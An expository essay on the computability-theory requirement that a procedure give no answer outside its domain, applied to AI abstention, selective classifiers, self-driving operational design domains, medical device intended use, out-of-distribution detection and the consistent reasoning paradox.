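# Requiring a procedure not to answer outside its domain: effective methods and AI systems that abstain

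## The optional clause and what it is compared with

In logic and computability theory, an effective method is a mechanical procedure that gives the correct answer to every problem in a stated class. Examples include long division and testing whether a number is prime by trying one divisor after another. The idea became important in 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each argued that no effective method can determine whether any given formula of predicate logic is provable.

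Some definitions of an effective method include an optional clause: given a problem from outside its class, the method must never return a result as if it were an answer. Builders of AI systems now want something that sounds similar. A model that names skin diseases from photographs will eventually receive a photograph of a tattoo, or of a disease missing from its training data. Its builders would rather it abstain, or pass the case to a doctor, than name a disease anyway.

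### What makes a method effective

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an effective method: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the desired result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error; a human being could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil; and carrying it out takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity. In the textbook *Computability Theory*, Enderton (2011) imagines a diligent clerk who is very good at following directions and not too clever. He sets no limit on the length of the instructions or on the clerk's time and paper, provided that the answer comes eventually.

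Experts have not settled on one characterization of an effective method (Salmon 2023, *Effective Procedures*), but the differences are small enough for a working definition. An effective method is a finite set of exact instructions that, when followed without ingenuity, gives the correct answer to every problem in a stated class after finitely many steps.

The words "in a stated class" matter because a procedure is effective only for some class of problems, and the same instructions may be worthless for another. Salmon builds this into his terminology, in which a decision procedure always tests for a property among things of some kind. One of his examples tests whether a note is a chord tone in a given musical key.

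One example is the truth-table test, which determines whether a formula of propositional logic is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its letters. Suppose someone asks the clerk whether "if everything here is green, then this cup here is green" is a logical truth. It is, but because of the word "everything", which propositional logic does not analyse. A clerk who replaces each half of the sentence with a single letter gets "if p then q", finds the row of the table where p is true and q is false, and reports that the sentence is not a logical truth.

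The report is wrong, but the truth-table test is still an effective method because the sentence lies outside its class. The error counts as a fault of the method only under the optional clause. A preliminary step that looks for words such as "everything" and "some", and stops without a verdict if the sentence contains any, would fix the fault.

### Which textbooks state the clause

Enderton wrote in 1977 that a procedure given an input outside the domain (the set of inputs for which the function has a value) may run forever or get stuck on an instruction it cannot execute, but it "must not pretend to produce a value". In his 2011 textbook, the clause is that the procedure "does not halt and return a value", which allows it to halt and return nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's logic notes, *Key Computability Concepts*, also include the clause, stating that the algorithm gives no output outside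 the domain.

George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey state a version of the clause for Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write marks on a tape. Where the function has no value, their machine either never halts or halts in a nonstandard configuration, an arrangement of marks that does not count as a number under the book's conventions. This version shows that the clause presupposes an agreed form for answers. Without one, nobody can tell an answer from a non-answer, which is any outcome not in that form, whether silence, an explicit signal or a hand-over to someone else.

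Stephen Kleene treats the clause as optional. His *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952) first states Church's thesis, the claim that every effectively calculable function falls within a formally defined class, for functions that have a value for every natural number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* point out this restriction. The clause makes no difference for these functions, since no number lies outside their domain. When Kleene moves on to functions that lack a value for some numbers, he splits the thesis in two. One part covers procedures that must yield no value for those numbers. In the other, readers "merely disregard what happens off this range". The choice matters because some classes have a method only if the clause is not required.

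Other definitions leave out this clause. The Stanford encyclopedia's four conditions concern only producing the desired result. Hartley Rogers's informal definition of an algorithm, in his 1967 treatise on recursive functions, requires an output for each input in a certain class and adds no rule for other inputs. *Answers to Selected Exercises*, from a course on Geoffrey Hunter's textbook *Metalogic*, calls a method effective if it always gives an answer "for the right class of problems". Logic Matters' *Partial functions and Church's Thesis* (2026) quotes the logician Alan Hamilton, who says an algorithm computes a function that is undefined for some inputs if it "yields the value of the function whenever it is defined".

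Hamilton aside, authors who start from a class of problems to solve tend to omit the clause, while those who start from a function that is undefined for some inputs tend to include it. This is probably because a procedure that returns values for those inputs computes a different function, so an author who wants to say which function a procedure computes has to specify what the procedure does on them. An author who only wants to solve a class of problems doesn't need to specify what happens outside it.

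### Three ways to compute 3 minus 5

A function is total if it has a value for every possible input. A partial function may lack a value for some inputs, though by convention total functions count as partial too. Subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another doesn't always give a natural number. For example, 3 minus 5 does not. Enderton gives two versions of subtraction on these numbers, a partial one that has no value when the second number is larger than the first, and a total one that has the value 0 in those cases.

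Procedures can likewise be total or partial. A total procedure halts with an output on every input, while a partial procedure may give no output on some. The three subtraction procedures below all give 2 for 5 minus 3.

The silent procedure counts up from the number to be subtracted until it reaches the other number, then reports how many steps it took. Barringer and colleagues write a function of this kind as a short recursive definition. For 5 minus 3, the count goes from 3 to 4 to 5, and the result is 2. For 3 minus 5, the count starts at 5 and goes to 6, 7, 8 and so on, so it never reaches 3 and never stops.

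The signalling procedure compares the two numbers first. If the second is larger, it prints "no value" and halts. Some logicians hold that a proper algorithm for a partial function must always report a missing value this way, though the usual convention does not require it.

The value-inventing procedure also compares the numbers first, but for 3 minus 5 it prints 0. Mathematicians sometimes do this deliberately when they formalize mathematics for a computer, because they have to decide what a function returns outside its domain. *Partial functions and undefined terms* describes the option of picking a convenient value, such as 0 for the inverse of 0.

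Kleene observes that an algorithm can fail to yield a number either by never terminating or by terminating without a number. One can easily rewrite an algorithm that terminates without a number so that it prints 0 instead or runs forever. It is harder to make an algorithm that runs forever signal its failure, because the fact that it is still running never shows that it won't stop later.

The clause rules out a procedure if its output for 3 minus 5 looks like an answer, whether or not the procedure is total. The value-inventing procedure outputs 0, and a person who receives it cannot tell it from the 0 that is the correct answer to 5 minus 5. The signalling and value-inventing procedures are both total, but the clause permits only the signalling one. It also permits the silent procedure, which is partial.

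Reading the code of the value-inventing procedure would not reveal a fault either. If someone wanted Enderton's total version of subtraction, 0 would be the right answer for 3 minus 5, and the procedure would be effective for all pairs of numbers. It breaks the clause only if the people who use it choose a problem class that excludes such pairs.

### Conventions that do without the clause

Two neighbouring fields regularly drop the clause, and in both the omission is deliberate.

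In complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need, a promise problem comes with a guarantee about the input. The algorithm must be correct when the guarantee holds. When the guarantee doesn't hold, the algorithm may do anything, including give a wrong answer or never stop. For example, binary search can find whether 7 is on a list of numbers that is guaranteed to be in ascending order. It looks at the middle entry, discards the half where 7 cannot be, and repeats. Given the unordered list 7, 1, 9, it looks at the 1, discards everything to the left, finds only the 9, and reports that 7 is absent. This answer is wrong, but the algorithm still solves the promise problem because the list was not in ascending order.

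Efficiency is one reason to accept this. Binary search reads about twenty entries in a list of a million. Enforcing the clause would mean also checking that the list is in order, which requires reading all million.

The other convention comes from program correctness, where a specification pairs a precondition on the inputs with a postcondition on the result. When the precondition holds, the procedure must terminate in a state that satisfies the postcondition. The computer scientists Leavens and Wing illustrate this with a procedure for the factorial (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24). Their first specification requires only that the input be "not too big". They call it ill-defined because it allows −3, which has no factorial, so the postcondition makes no sense for that input. The improved version also requires the input to be nonnegative. A procedure that meets it may still return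 42 for −3, or crash, because the specification has the form "if the precondition holds, then the result is correct", and a statement of that form is true whenever its "if" part is false.

The optional clause determines who must check whether an input belongs to the class. A precondition makes the caller responsible for not sending −3, whereas the clause requires the procedure to respond to −3 with a non-answer. Relying on the caller works well when the caller is other software whose author has read the specification. A patient who uploads a photograph to a skin-disease model is also a caller, but often cannot know which diseases the model covers.

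### Selective classifiers

A classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. Machine-learning researchers let it abstain by adding a selector. The resulting selective classifier is a pair made up of a predictor f, which proposes a label for each input x, and a selector g, which determines whether the user receives that label. If g(x) = 1, the user receives f(x), and if g(x) = 0, the user receives a non-answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that the pair answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Suppose the skin-disease model is given ten photographs, nine showing diseases it was built for and one showing a tattoo, for which any disease name is an error. On its own, the predictor gets seven right and three wrong, an error rate of 30 per cent. If the selector releases six of these predictions, five right and one wrong, coverage is 6/10, or 60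 per cent, and selective risk is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The selector also withholds two correct predictions.

Coverage and selective risk do not measure whether a system follows the clause. The one wrong answer the system gave might be a disease name for the tattoo, or it might be an ordinary misdiagnosis, with the answer for the tattoo withheld. Both measures are the same in either case, but the system follows the clause only in the second. The selector also withheld two correct answers to problems inside the class, which an effective method may never do.

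Without a selector, an ordinary classifier is a total procedure. It scores every label and returns the one with the highest score, so it gives an answer for any image of the right size. If the model was trained on five diseases, it labels a photo of a tattoo as one of the five, much as subtraction on the natural numbers can be made total by setting 3 minus 5 to 0. With a selector, the procedure is still total, but it can signal that it is not answering. Running forever, a major concern of computability theory, is hardly an issue for a classifier that performs a fixed number of steps on each input. The difficulty is instead in building a selector that can tell a tattoo from a disease without an exact definition of either. Does the distinction between total and partial procedures then help us specify what safe abstention requires?

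## Stating the domain of a learned system

The clause cannot apply to a procedure until someone has stated which problems belong to the procedure's class. For subtraction on the natural numbers, the class is easy to state: it contains every pair whose second number is no larger than its first. A learned system, which gets its behaviour from training examples rather than rules a programmer wrote, comes with no such statement. Builders, regulators and researchers define its domain in four ways: by the conditions in which it is to operate, by its purpose, by the distribution of its training data, or by the inputs it gets right. The same input often falls inside the domain under one definition and outside it under another.

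### A written list of operating conditions

Makers of self-driving cars write the most detailed lists, which they call operational design domains. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, which defines the term as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft global regulation would require manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A taxi service might limit its domain to the mapped streets of one city, at up to 50 kilometres an hour, when there is no snow.

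California has a similar requirement for autonomous vehicles. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state finalized in April 2026, requires a manufacturer to identify the operational design domain and certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode outside" it.

For a self-driving car, continuing to drive is equivalent to returning an answer. A moving car cannot abstain by doing nothing, so it has to perform a manoeuvre or hand over control. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires that when a car leaves its domain, either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows more options.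 Its strategy for reaching the boundary may include a stop, remote help or a lower top speed. A car that only slows down is still driving, so it meets the requirement not to answer outside its domain only if it has not yet crossed the boundary.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first worldwide rules in June 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), a draft regulation on approving automated vehicles will come into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

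A list of conditions leaves open how to treat any it omits. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (April 2026) proposed a correction to the guidance on the UN rules because the operational design domain does not define traffic behaviour. Two towns can have the same road types, weather and lighting but drivers who behave quite differently at junctions. Someone also has to turn a phrase such as "heavy rain" into a measurement the car can take.

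The list also doesn't show whether the car drives well in the listed conditions. It records only the conditions the designers intended, which is why California separately requires most manufacturers to test for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of the international standard for writing these lists, describes the domain as unlimited for a car at level 5, the highest level of automation. The clause therefore forbids nothing for such a car, just as it forbids nothing for a total function.

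### A statement of intended use

Medical regulators ask what a device is for, which patients it suits and what equipment it needs. The EyeArt program examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The US medical regulator, the FDA (2023), cleared version 2.2.0 for "adults diagnosed with diabetes who have not been previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy". The clinic must use one of three named cameras with a 45-degree field of view and take two pictures of each eye. The program checks each eye for disease that is more than mild and for disease that threatens sight. The possible outputs are "negative", "positive" and "ungradable".

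An "ungradable" result is a non-answer, but it does not mark the edge of the stated domain. According to the FDA's summary, the program may be unable to analyse a patient's images because their quality is poor or a view is missing. A blurred photograph of an eligible patient can therefore get a non-answer even though the patient is inside the domain. In the clearance trial, 90.4% of participants got a result without drops to widen their pupils, and about 99% got one after staff used drops where necessary. Neither reason applies to a sharp photograph of someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, who is outside the domain.

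The program cannot determine who is eligible from the photograph alone. Two patients could have identical retinal photographs even though only one has an earlier diagnosis, and a program that receives only photographs has to treat them alike. It will either answer for the ineligible patient, which violates the clause, or refuse to answer for the eligible one. The clinic therefore has to supply the missing fact, either by entering the patient's history as a further input or by not using the program on ineligible patients.

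A regulator can also change such a domain so that it excludes a patient whose condition is the same as before. The statement for EyeArt's previous version named two Canon cameras and excluded people with an earlier diagnosis of *more than mild* retinopathy. The new statement adds a Topcon camera and excludes people with an earlier diagnosis of *any* retinopathy. A patient with an earlier diagnosis of mild retinopathy, photographed with one of the two Canon cameras, was therefore inside the old domain but is outside the new one.

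The statement specifies where clinics may use EyeArt, but it does not guarantee that every answer given there is right. In the trial, EyeArt with the Canon cameras missed 3 of the 73 eyes that had more than mild disease and received a result. The statement therefore does not make the program an effective method for the patients it covers.

### The training distribution

Machine-learning researchers usually define the domain by the training data. They treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution, and call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike those draws. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes out-of-distribution inputs at one point as lying outside the support of the training distribution, and at others as differing significantly from it or as belonging to classes that the model has not encountered. These descriptions cover different sets of inputs.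 Because the clause requires a set and a distribution only assigns probabilities, someone also has to add a rule that turns the probabilities into a boundary.

One rule counts an input as inside the domain if it belongs to the distribution's support, which is roughly the set of all inputs that the distribution could produce. For a die, the support is the numbers 1 to 6, so 7 is outside. A bell curve's support is the whole number line, so the rule excludes nothing. Photographs may have the same problem. If random noise in a camera could in principle produce any pattern of pixels, then even a picture of a chair is in the support of a distribution of skin photographs, though its probability is vanishingly small.

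Another rule treats regions of low density, where training examples are rare, as outside. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use two bell curves to show how this can go wrong. The training values come from a curve centred on 0 and the foreign values from a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. At any value x, the foreign density divided by the training density is

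e^(2x − 2).

At x = 2 this ratio is about 7.4, so if the two sources are equally common, the value is probably foreign. At x = −3 it is about 0.0003, so the value almost certainly comes from the training source. Yet the training density at −3 is about a twelfth of the training density at 2. A builder who rejects low-density values would therefore reject −3 before 2, even though 2 is more likely to be foreign. Rarity in training is not enough to tell whether a value is foreign, because that also depends on which values the other source produces.

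An input can also have high probability density without being typical. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, and each toss has a 60% chance of landing heads. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but it almost never occurs, because sequences with about 60 heads are vastly more numerous, though each is less probable. A rule that rejects only improbable sequences would accept 100 heads. Li and colleagues note that one can look for typical inputs instead of dense regions, but that there are several notions of typicality and choosing among them can be arbitrary.

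Researchers also sort out-of-distribution inputs by what has changed. In a covariate shift, the appearance changes but the right label stays the same, as when a model trained on photographs of cats receives a cartoon cat. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new category, so none of the model's labels is right. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports a test of semantic shift on models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test used microscopy images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian art of geometric and floral patterns. ImageNet has no class for either, and the models spread the images across many unrelated labels.

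### The inputs that the model gets right

Under the remaining definition, the domain is the set of inputs that the model answers correctly. This makes every procedure effective for some class, even though the definition seems close to what a user cares about. A program that prints "benign" for every photograph of a skin lesion is right about all the benign ones, so it counts as an effective method for benign lesions. The program is useless, because anyone who knew that a lesion was benign would already have the answer.

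With long division, somebody chooses the class of inputs first and then proves that the method is correct for all of it. With a learned system, the builder starts with the model and then has to find out which inputs it answers correctly by comparing its answers with the truth, one input at a time. This is possible only where the truth is available from another source. A test set measures the share of inputs that the model gets right, but the builder can't use that share to determine whether the model will be right about the next photograph.

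### One model and four photographs

Suppose the skin-disease model learned its five diseases, including melanoma, from photographs taken with one type of camera. Its written list requires that camera, good light and a close-up of skin. Its intended use is to help doctors diagnose skin conditions in adults. A doctor gives it four photographs: a melanoma taken with a new camera, a disease that was not in the training data, a chair, and a melanoma that lacks the usual dark pigment. The training data contained a few melanomas of this last kind.

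| Photograph | Written list | Intended use | Training distribution | Can the model be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, new camera | Outside | Inside | Outside (covariate shift) | Yes |
| Sixth disease, usual camera | Inside | Inside | Outside (semantic shift) | No |
| Chair, usual camera | Outside | Outside | Outside (semantic shift) | No |
| Pale melanoma, usual camera | Inside | Inside | Inside, but in a low-density region | Yes, but it may fail |

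The chair is the only case on which all the definitions agree, and it matters least, because no doctor will act on a diagnosis of melanoma in a chair. The sixth disease is more dangerous because the doctor has followed every instruction and the patient is exactly the kind of person the model is meant for, but the model has no correct label to give.

A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, as the two melanomas show. The new camera may change the colours without hiding anything the model relies on, in which case the model diagnoses the melanoma correctly from a photograph unlike any in its training data. The pale melanoma comes from the same clinics and camera as the training data, but the model may still classify it as harmless. A selector that rejected inputs for being unfamiliar would discard a correct diagnosis in the first case and accept a missed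 cancer in the second.

The builder could amend the list so that it admits only the five diseases, which would correctly exclude the sixth. But then the doctor would have to know that the patient has one of the five before asking the model which one.

### What out-of-distribution detectors measure

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and compares the score with a threshold. Li and colleagues argue that the score should show whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data, that the most popular detectors measure something else, and that no small change to them will fix this. These detectors start from a classifier trained only on the familiar categories. Some measure how uncertain the classifier's choice of label is. Others measure how far the input's features, the numbers that the network computes from an image just before it picks a label,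 lie from the features of the training images.

Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. This makes sense, because a network can separate cats from trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs. A distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen foreign image as more foreign than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

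Detectors that measure uncertainty can mistake familiar inputs for foreign ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier's uncertainty about the label is high. These photographs still count as familiar because they come from the same source as the training images. When Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty-based detectors separated them from images of new categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The opposite error was also common. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of foreign ones.

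A test with text had even worse results. The language model BART had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and it was right about 96.3% of familiar pairs. With thresholds of the same kind, the detectors accepted more than 95% of the pairs from SNLI and more than 92% of those from QNLI, two unfamiliar collections. These results are harder to interpret because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so BART may well be right about many of its pairs, and a user would not want those rejected.

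Researchers have proposed several remedies, and Li and colleagues tested the main ones:

- **An extra "anything else" class.** A network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, as it should, but failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Training the model to be unsure about outliers.** This improved detection on most tests with new categories. However, it cut accuracy by over 10% on images whose appearance had changed but whose labels still applied.
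- **Measuring doubt about the model itself.** Some methods estimate how far the training data leave the right model undetermined. This doubt shrinks as training data accumulate, while the foreign inputs remain as foreign as before. In a test with three classes, detection became worse as the training set grew.
- **Larger models.** Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from the largest model they tested, it fell more than 5% short of perfect separation on a difficult set of new categories.
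- **Modelling the density of the training data directly.** Making the density model a worse fit to ImageNet features steadily improved its detection of foreign images.

The results for outliers suggest that training the model to be unsure about anything strange, in order to catch the sixth disease, may lose correct diagnoses of images from the new camera. Li and colleagues therefore advise builders to decide first whether a model should handle changed inputs or flag them.

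Detectors still have some use despite these serious failures. Li and colleagues report that training on many classes beforehand generally improves detection, and the extra class worked when the foreign inputs resembled those in training. A builder who expects tattoos can therefore collect photographs of them for training. A defender of uncertainty scores could also argue that the doctor wants to know whether the diagnosis is correct, and that where the photograph came from matters only as a clue to that. If a photograph shows two diseases, a model that can name only one has good reason to abstain, even though the abstention would count as a false alarm in Li and colleagues' test. I find this defence more convincing for familiar inputs than for new diseases, where a model can be confident but has no chance of being right.

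Accuracy on familiar images does not reliably indicate how well a detector works either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) showed this by testing 21 detection methods on 56 networks that share one architecture but differ in training, using eight sets of foreign images. A builder who improves the skin model's diagnoses therefore has to test its detector again.

### What the clause can require

When a written list of conditions defines the domain, the clause has a definite meaning wherever the system can measure those conditions. A driverless taxi can compare its position with a map and stop before it leaves the permitted streets, and an inspector can test whether it does. But the clause does not require the system to abstain under conditions the list omits, however dangerous they are.

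When a statement of intended use defines the domain, the requirement not to answer outside it applies to the device and the clinic together. EyeArt can withhold a result for a blurred photograph, but someone at the clinic has to ask the patient about earlier diagnoses. An assessment of the software alone would miss the clinic's part.

If the training distribution defines the domain, a requirement never to answer outside it has no exact meaning until someone draws a boundary. A builder can instead choose a source other than the training data, such as photographs of tattoos or of ten other diseases, and measure how often the model answers inputs from it. That rate may be quite different for another source.

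If the domain is the set of inputs that the model gets right, the clause forbids every wrong answer. For yes-or-no questions, complying with it is as hard as the original problem. A selector that could detect every wrong answer could also reverse it, so the model and selector together would answer every question correctly.

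## Checking whether any procedure can meet the requirement

Even when the problem class is stated exactly, there may be no procedure that meets the requirement not to answer outside it. Whether one exists depends on how well a procedure can recognise members of the class.

A class is decidable if some procedure, called a decider, always halts and correctly reports whether an input belongs to the class. It is semi-decidable if some procedure, called a recogniser, halts on every member and runs forever on everything else. Every decidable class is also semi-decidable, because a programmer can make a decider loop forever instead of reporting "no".

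### Two equivalences

Suppose a builder already has a method M that correctly answers every problem in a class C. Outside C, M may do anything, including return nonsense. Two results tell the builder whether a safer method exists:

- A method that is correct on C and satisfies the clause exists exactly when C is semi-decidable.
- A method that is correct on C, always halts, and prints "outside" for every input outside C exists exactly when C is decidable.

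To prove the first result, suppose that C is semi-decidable. The new method runs a recogniser for C on the input and, if the recogniser halts, runs M and returns its answer. If the input is in C, the recogniser halts and M's answer is correct. Otherwise, the recogniser runs forever, so M never starts and the method never answers.

For the other direction, suppose some method N is correct on C and satisfies the clause. Then a recogniser for C can run N on the input, halt if N returns an answer, and loop forever if N stops with a non-answer. Since N returns answers for every member of C and for nothing else, the recogniser halts on exactly the members of C. Answers must have an agreed form, because otherwise the recogniser could not distinguish them from non-answers.

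The second result has a similar proof. If C has a decider, the new method runs it first, prints "outside" if the input is not in C, and otherwise runs M. Conversely, if a method always halts and prints "outside" for exactly the inputs outside C, replacing all its other outputs with "inside" turns it into a decider for C.

Neither condition refers to M. Finding a method for C may have taken centuries, but once the builder has one, whether any method satisfies the clause depends only on the class.

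### Three classes compared

Suppose the problem is to halve a whole number and give the result as a whole number. Its domain is the even numbers, which are a decidable class, so a method can look at the last digit, print "outside" if it is odd, and otherwise divide by two.

Programs that halt, each taken with its input, form a semi-decidable class. If the problem is to give a program's output, running the program produces the correct answer when it halts and no answer otherwise, so this method satisfies the clause.

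No method can also print "outside" for every program that never halts, because the class is not decidable. Suppose it had a decider, H. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program halts when run on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "never halts". When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong about D whichever answer it gives, so no such decider exists.

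The third class contains the programs that never halt, and the problem is to say whether they halt. Printing "never halts" every time is correct for the whole class, so the class has an effective method. But no method for it satisfies the clause. If one did, the class would have a recogniser, and someone could run it alongside any program, alternating one step of each. The recogniser would stop exactly when the program never halts, so seeing which of the two stopped would decide whether the program halts, and no procedure can decide that for every program.

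| Class | Problem | Method that ignores the clause | Can a method satisfy the clause? | Can it also always halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | Give half the number | Divide by two | Yes | Yes |
| Programs that halt | Give the output | Run the program | Yes | No |
| Programs that never halt | Does it halt? | Print "never halts" | No | No |

Adding the clause to the definition therefore means that fewer classes have an effective method. This is why Kleene needed two versions of Church's thesis for functions that lack a value for some numbers.

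In the third example, the class already determines the answer, as with the program that prints "benign" for benign lesions, but the result doesn't depend on this. Suppose the problem is instead to count the letters in the text of a program that never halts. The answer now varies from program to program, and counting always gives it correctly. Still, no method satisfies the clause, because the class is the same.

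A builder faced with such a class can choose a smaller one. For example, a procedure can run a program, record its complete state at every step, and print "never halts" if the same state occurs twice. A program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, so this answer is always right. The procedure gives no answer for a program that counts upwards forever, because that program never repeats a state. It therefore satisfies the clause for programs that repeat a state, but not for all programs that run forever.

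### When a procedure must always answer

For some classes, a procedure that is required to answer everywhere will give some wrong answers inside the class, even if nobody cares what it answers outside.

Some programs output 0 or 1 when run on their own text, and the problem is to say which of the two a given program in this class outputs. A procedure can do this by running the program on its own text and returning the output only if it is 0 or 1. It answers correctly for every program in the class and gives no answer for programs outside it, as the clause requires.

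Let T be any total procedure that outputs 0 or 1 for every program. Someone can use T to write a program, Opposite, that takes the text of a program, runs T on it, and outputs 1 if T outputs 0 and 0 if T outputs 1. Opposite always halts because T does, so it outputs 0 or 1 when run on its own text, which puts it in the class. But that output is the opposite of T's answer for Opposite, so T is wrong about a member of the class.

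Correcting T for this one program doesn't help, because the corrected procedure is also total and so has its own Opposite. T must make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could list them with their correct answers and obtain a total procedure that makes none, which is impossible.

Suppose T may also print "don't know". Opposite then needs an instruction to output 0 whenever T prints "don't know". It still always outputs 0 or 1, so it is still in the class. T can now avoid an error about Opposite only by printing "don't know", even though running Opposite would give the answer. A procedure for this class that always halts and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some programs in the class.

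Some classes do not have this problem. For example, a procedure that prints "never halts" for every program is total, and it is correct about every program that never halts.

### A paradox about consistent reasoning

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, found the same effect in a simple arithmetic problem. A patient receives two treatments, which deliver a drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The problem is to decide how long each should last so that the total dose is 1 and the total time is as short as possible. If a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the time is equally good.

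The problem becomes hard because the question may describe each rate with a computer program, an approach Bastounis and colleagues take from Turing. Given a whole number n, the program prints a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the number it describes. Many different programs describe the same number, such as 1/2, and two questions are equivalent if they describe the same rates, even if they use different programs. Bastounis and colleagues say that an AI reasons consistently if it always halts and, whenever it is correct on one question, is also correct on every equivalent question.

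They prove that an AI can do well if it doesn't have to reason consistently. Suppose one question is chosen for each pair of rates in a collection where the larger rate is always 1/2. Some AI answers all the chosen questions correctly and never answers any other question wrongly, though it may run forever on those. It requests approximations to the two rates that are off by at most 2⁻ⁿ, for larger and larger n. Once the approximations differ by more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, the AI can determine which rate is larger. This never happens if the rates are equal, but only one chosen question has equal rates (both 1/2), so the AI can store that question with a correct answer.

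By contrast, an AI that must answer every version of every question is wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. The proof uses a program much like Opposite. The program prints approximations of two rates, both 1/2 at first, while it runs the AI on this same question. If the AI chooses the second treatment, the program lowers the second rate slightly, which makes the first treatment correct. If the AI gives any other answer, the program lowers the first rate slightly, which makes the second treatment correct. The change is small enough to be consistent with the approximations already printed.

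The AI must answer questions with equal rates after a finite time, without knowing that the rates are equal. Whatever rule it uses to stop comparing, someone can write a question in which the rates first differ beyond the point where it stops. This is surprising because the questions with equal rates seem easy, since every division of the time is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues point out that their problem is strictly easier than deciding which programs halt. Someone who could decide halting could solve it, but solving it would not be enough to decide halting. The same is true of predicting whether a program outputs 0 or 1 when run on its own text, where a procedure may give any answer for programs that output neither.

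Two further parts of the paradox concern checking and explaining answers. No program that always halts can correctly judge, for every question, whether an AI that always gives plausible answers was right. This holds even if the program receives a correct solution, because a question with equal rates has many correct solutions and the AI may have given a different one. There is also a question that an AI answers correctly, although the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that its answer is correct. This last result assumes that the axioms prove no false statements of a certain simple kind.

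Randomness doesn't help with checking either. Suppose a checker uses random numbers and judges the AI correctly with probability above 1/2 on every question in some set. A non-random checker can simulate it on all sequences of random bits of increasing length until one verdict has more than half of the total probability. That verdict must be correct, so the non-random checker is always right on the same set.

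Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an artificial general intelligence cannot be "almost sure". This is stronger than what they prove, which concerns checkers that beat a coin toss on every question. The theorem doesn't exclude a checker that is right on 95% of the questions people actually ask and always wrong on a few others.

### Knowing when to give up

Bastounis and colleagues propose that an AI should be able to say "I don't know". They call an AI trustworthy if every answer it gives is correct, and they associate an "I don't know" function with each trustworthy AI. The function is 1 for inputs the AI answers and 0 for inputs on which it always says "I don't know".

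The paper then considers which functions of this kind are possible. A program may compute such a function directly, in which case the inputs with value 1 form a decidable class. This case is labelled Δ₁ in the paper's main text and Δ₀ in its supplement. A wider class, Σ₁ (Sigma-1), contains the functions whose values a program can approach from below. The program receives the input and a whole number n, and it outputs 0 or 1. As n grows, the output may change from 0 to 1 but never back, and it eventually settles on the correct value. The inputs with value 1 then form a semi-decidable class.

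Bastounis and colleagues call the number n a "giving up" parameter, and it works like a time limit. They prove that a trustworthy AI with a given "I don't know" function exists exactly when the function is decidable and some algorithm is correct on every input where the function has value 1. With a giving-up parameter, the condition is the same except that the function only has to be in Σ₁. These results restate the two equivalences above, with the AI's "I don't know" replacing silence or "outside".

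For the two treatments, suppose that a₁ is 1/2, a₂ is smaller by 4⁻¹⁰ (about a millionth), and the programs that describe them happen to print the exact values. The AI compares the rates more precisely as n increases. Up to n = 21, the difference is no larger than the possible error, so an AI that stops there answers "I don't know". At n = 22, the difference exceeds the possible error, so the AI recommends the first treatment. If the rates are equal, the AI answers "I don't know" for every n. Bastounis and colleagues prove that without the parameter n, no trustworthy AI can answer every question with unequal rates and answer "I don't know" to all the others.

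For any fixed value of the parameter, the AI always halts and is never wrong, but it withholds some answers it would give with more time. A user who reads "I don't know" therefore can't tell whether the question has no single answer or the AI needed longer. Replying "outside" instead would be a mistake, because the AI hasn't established that the question is outside its domain.

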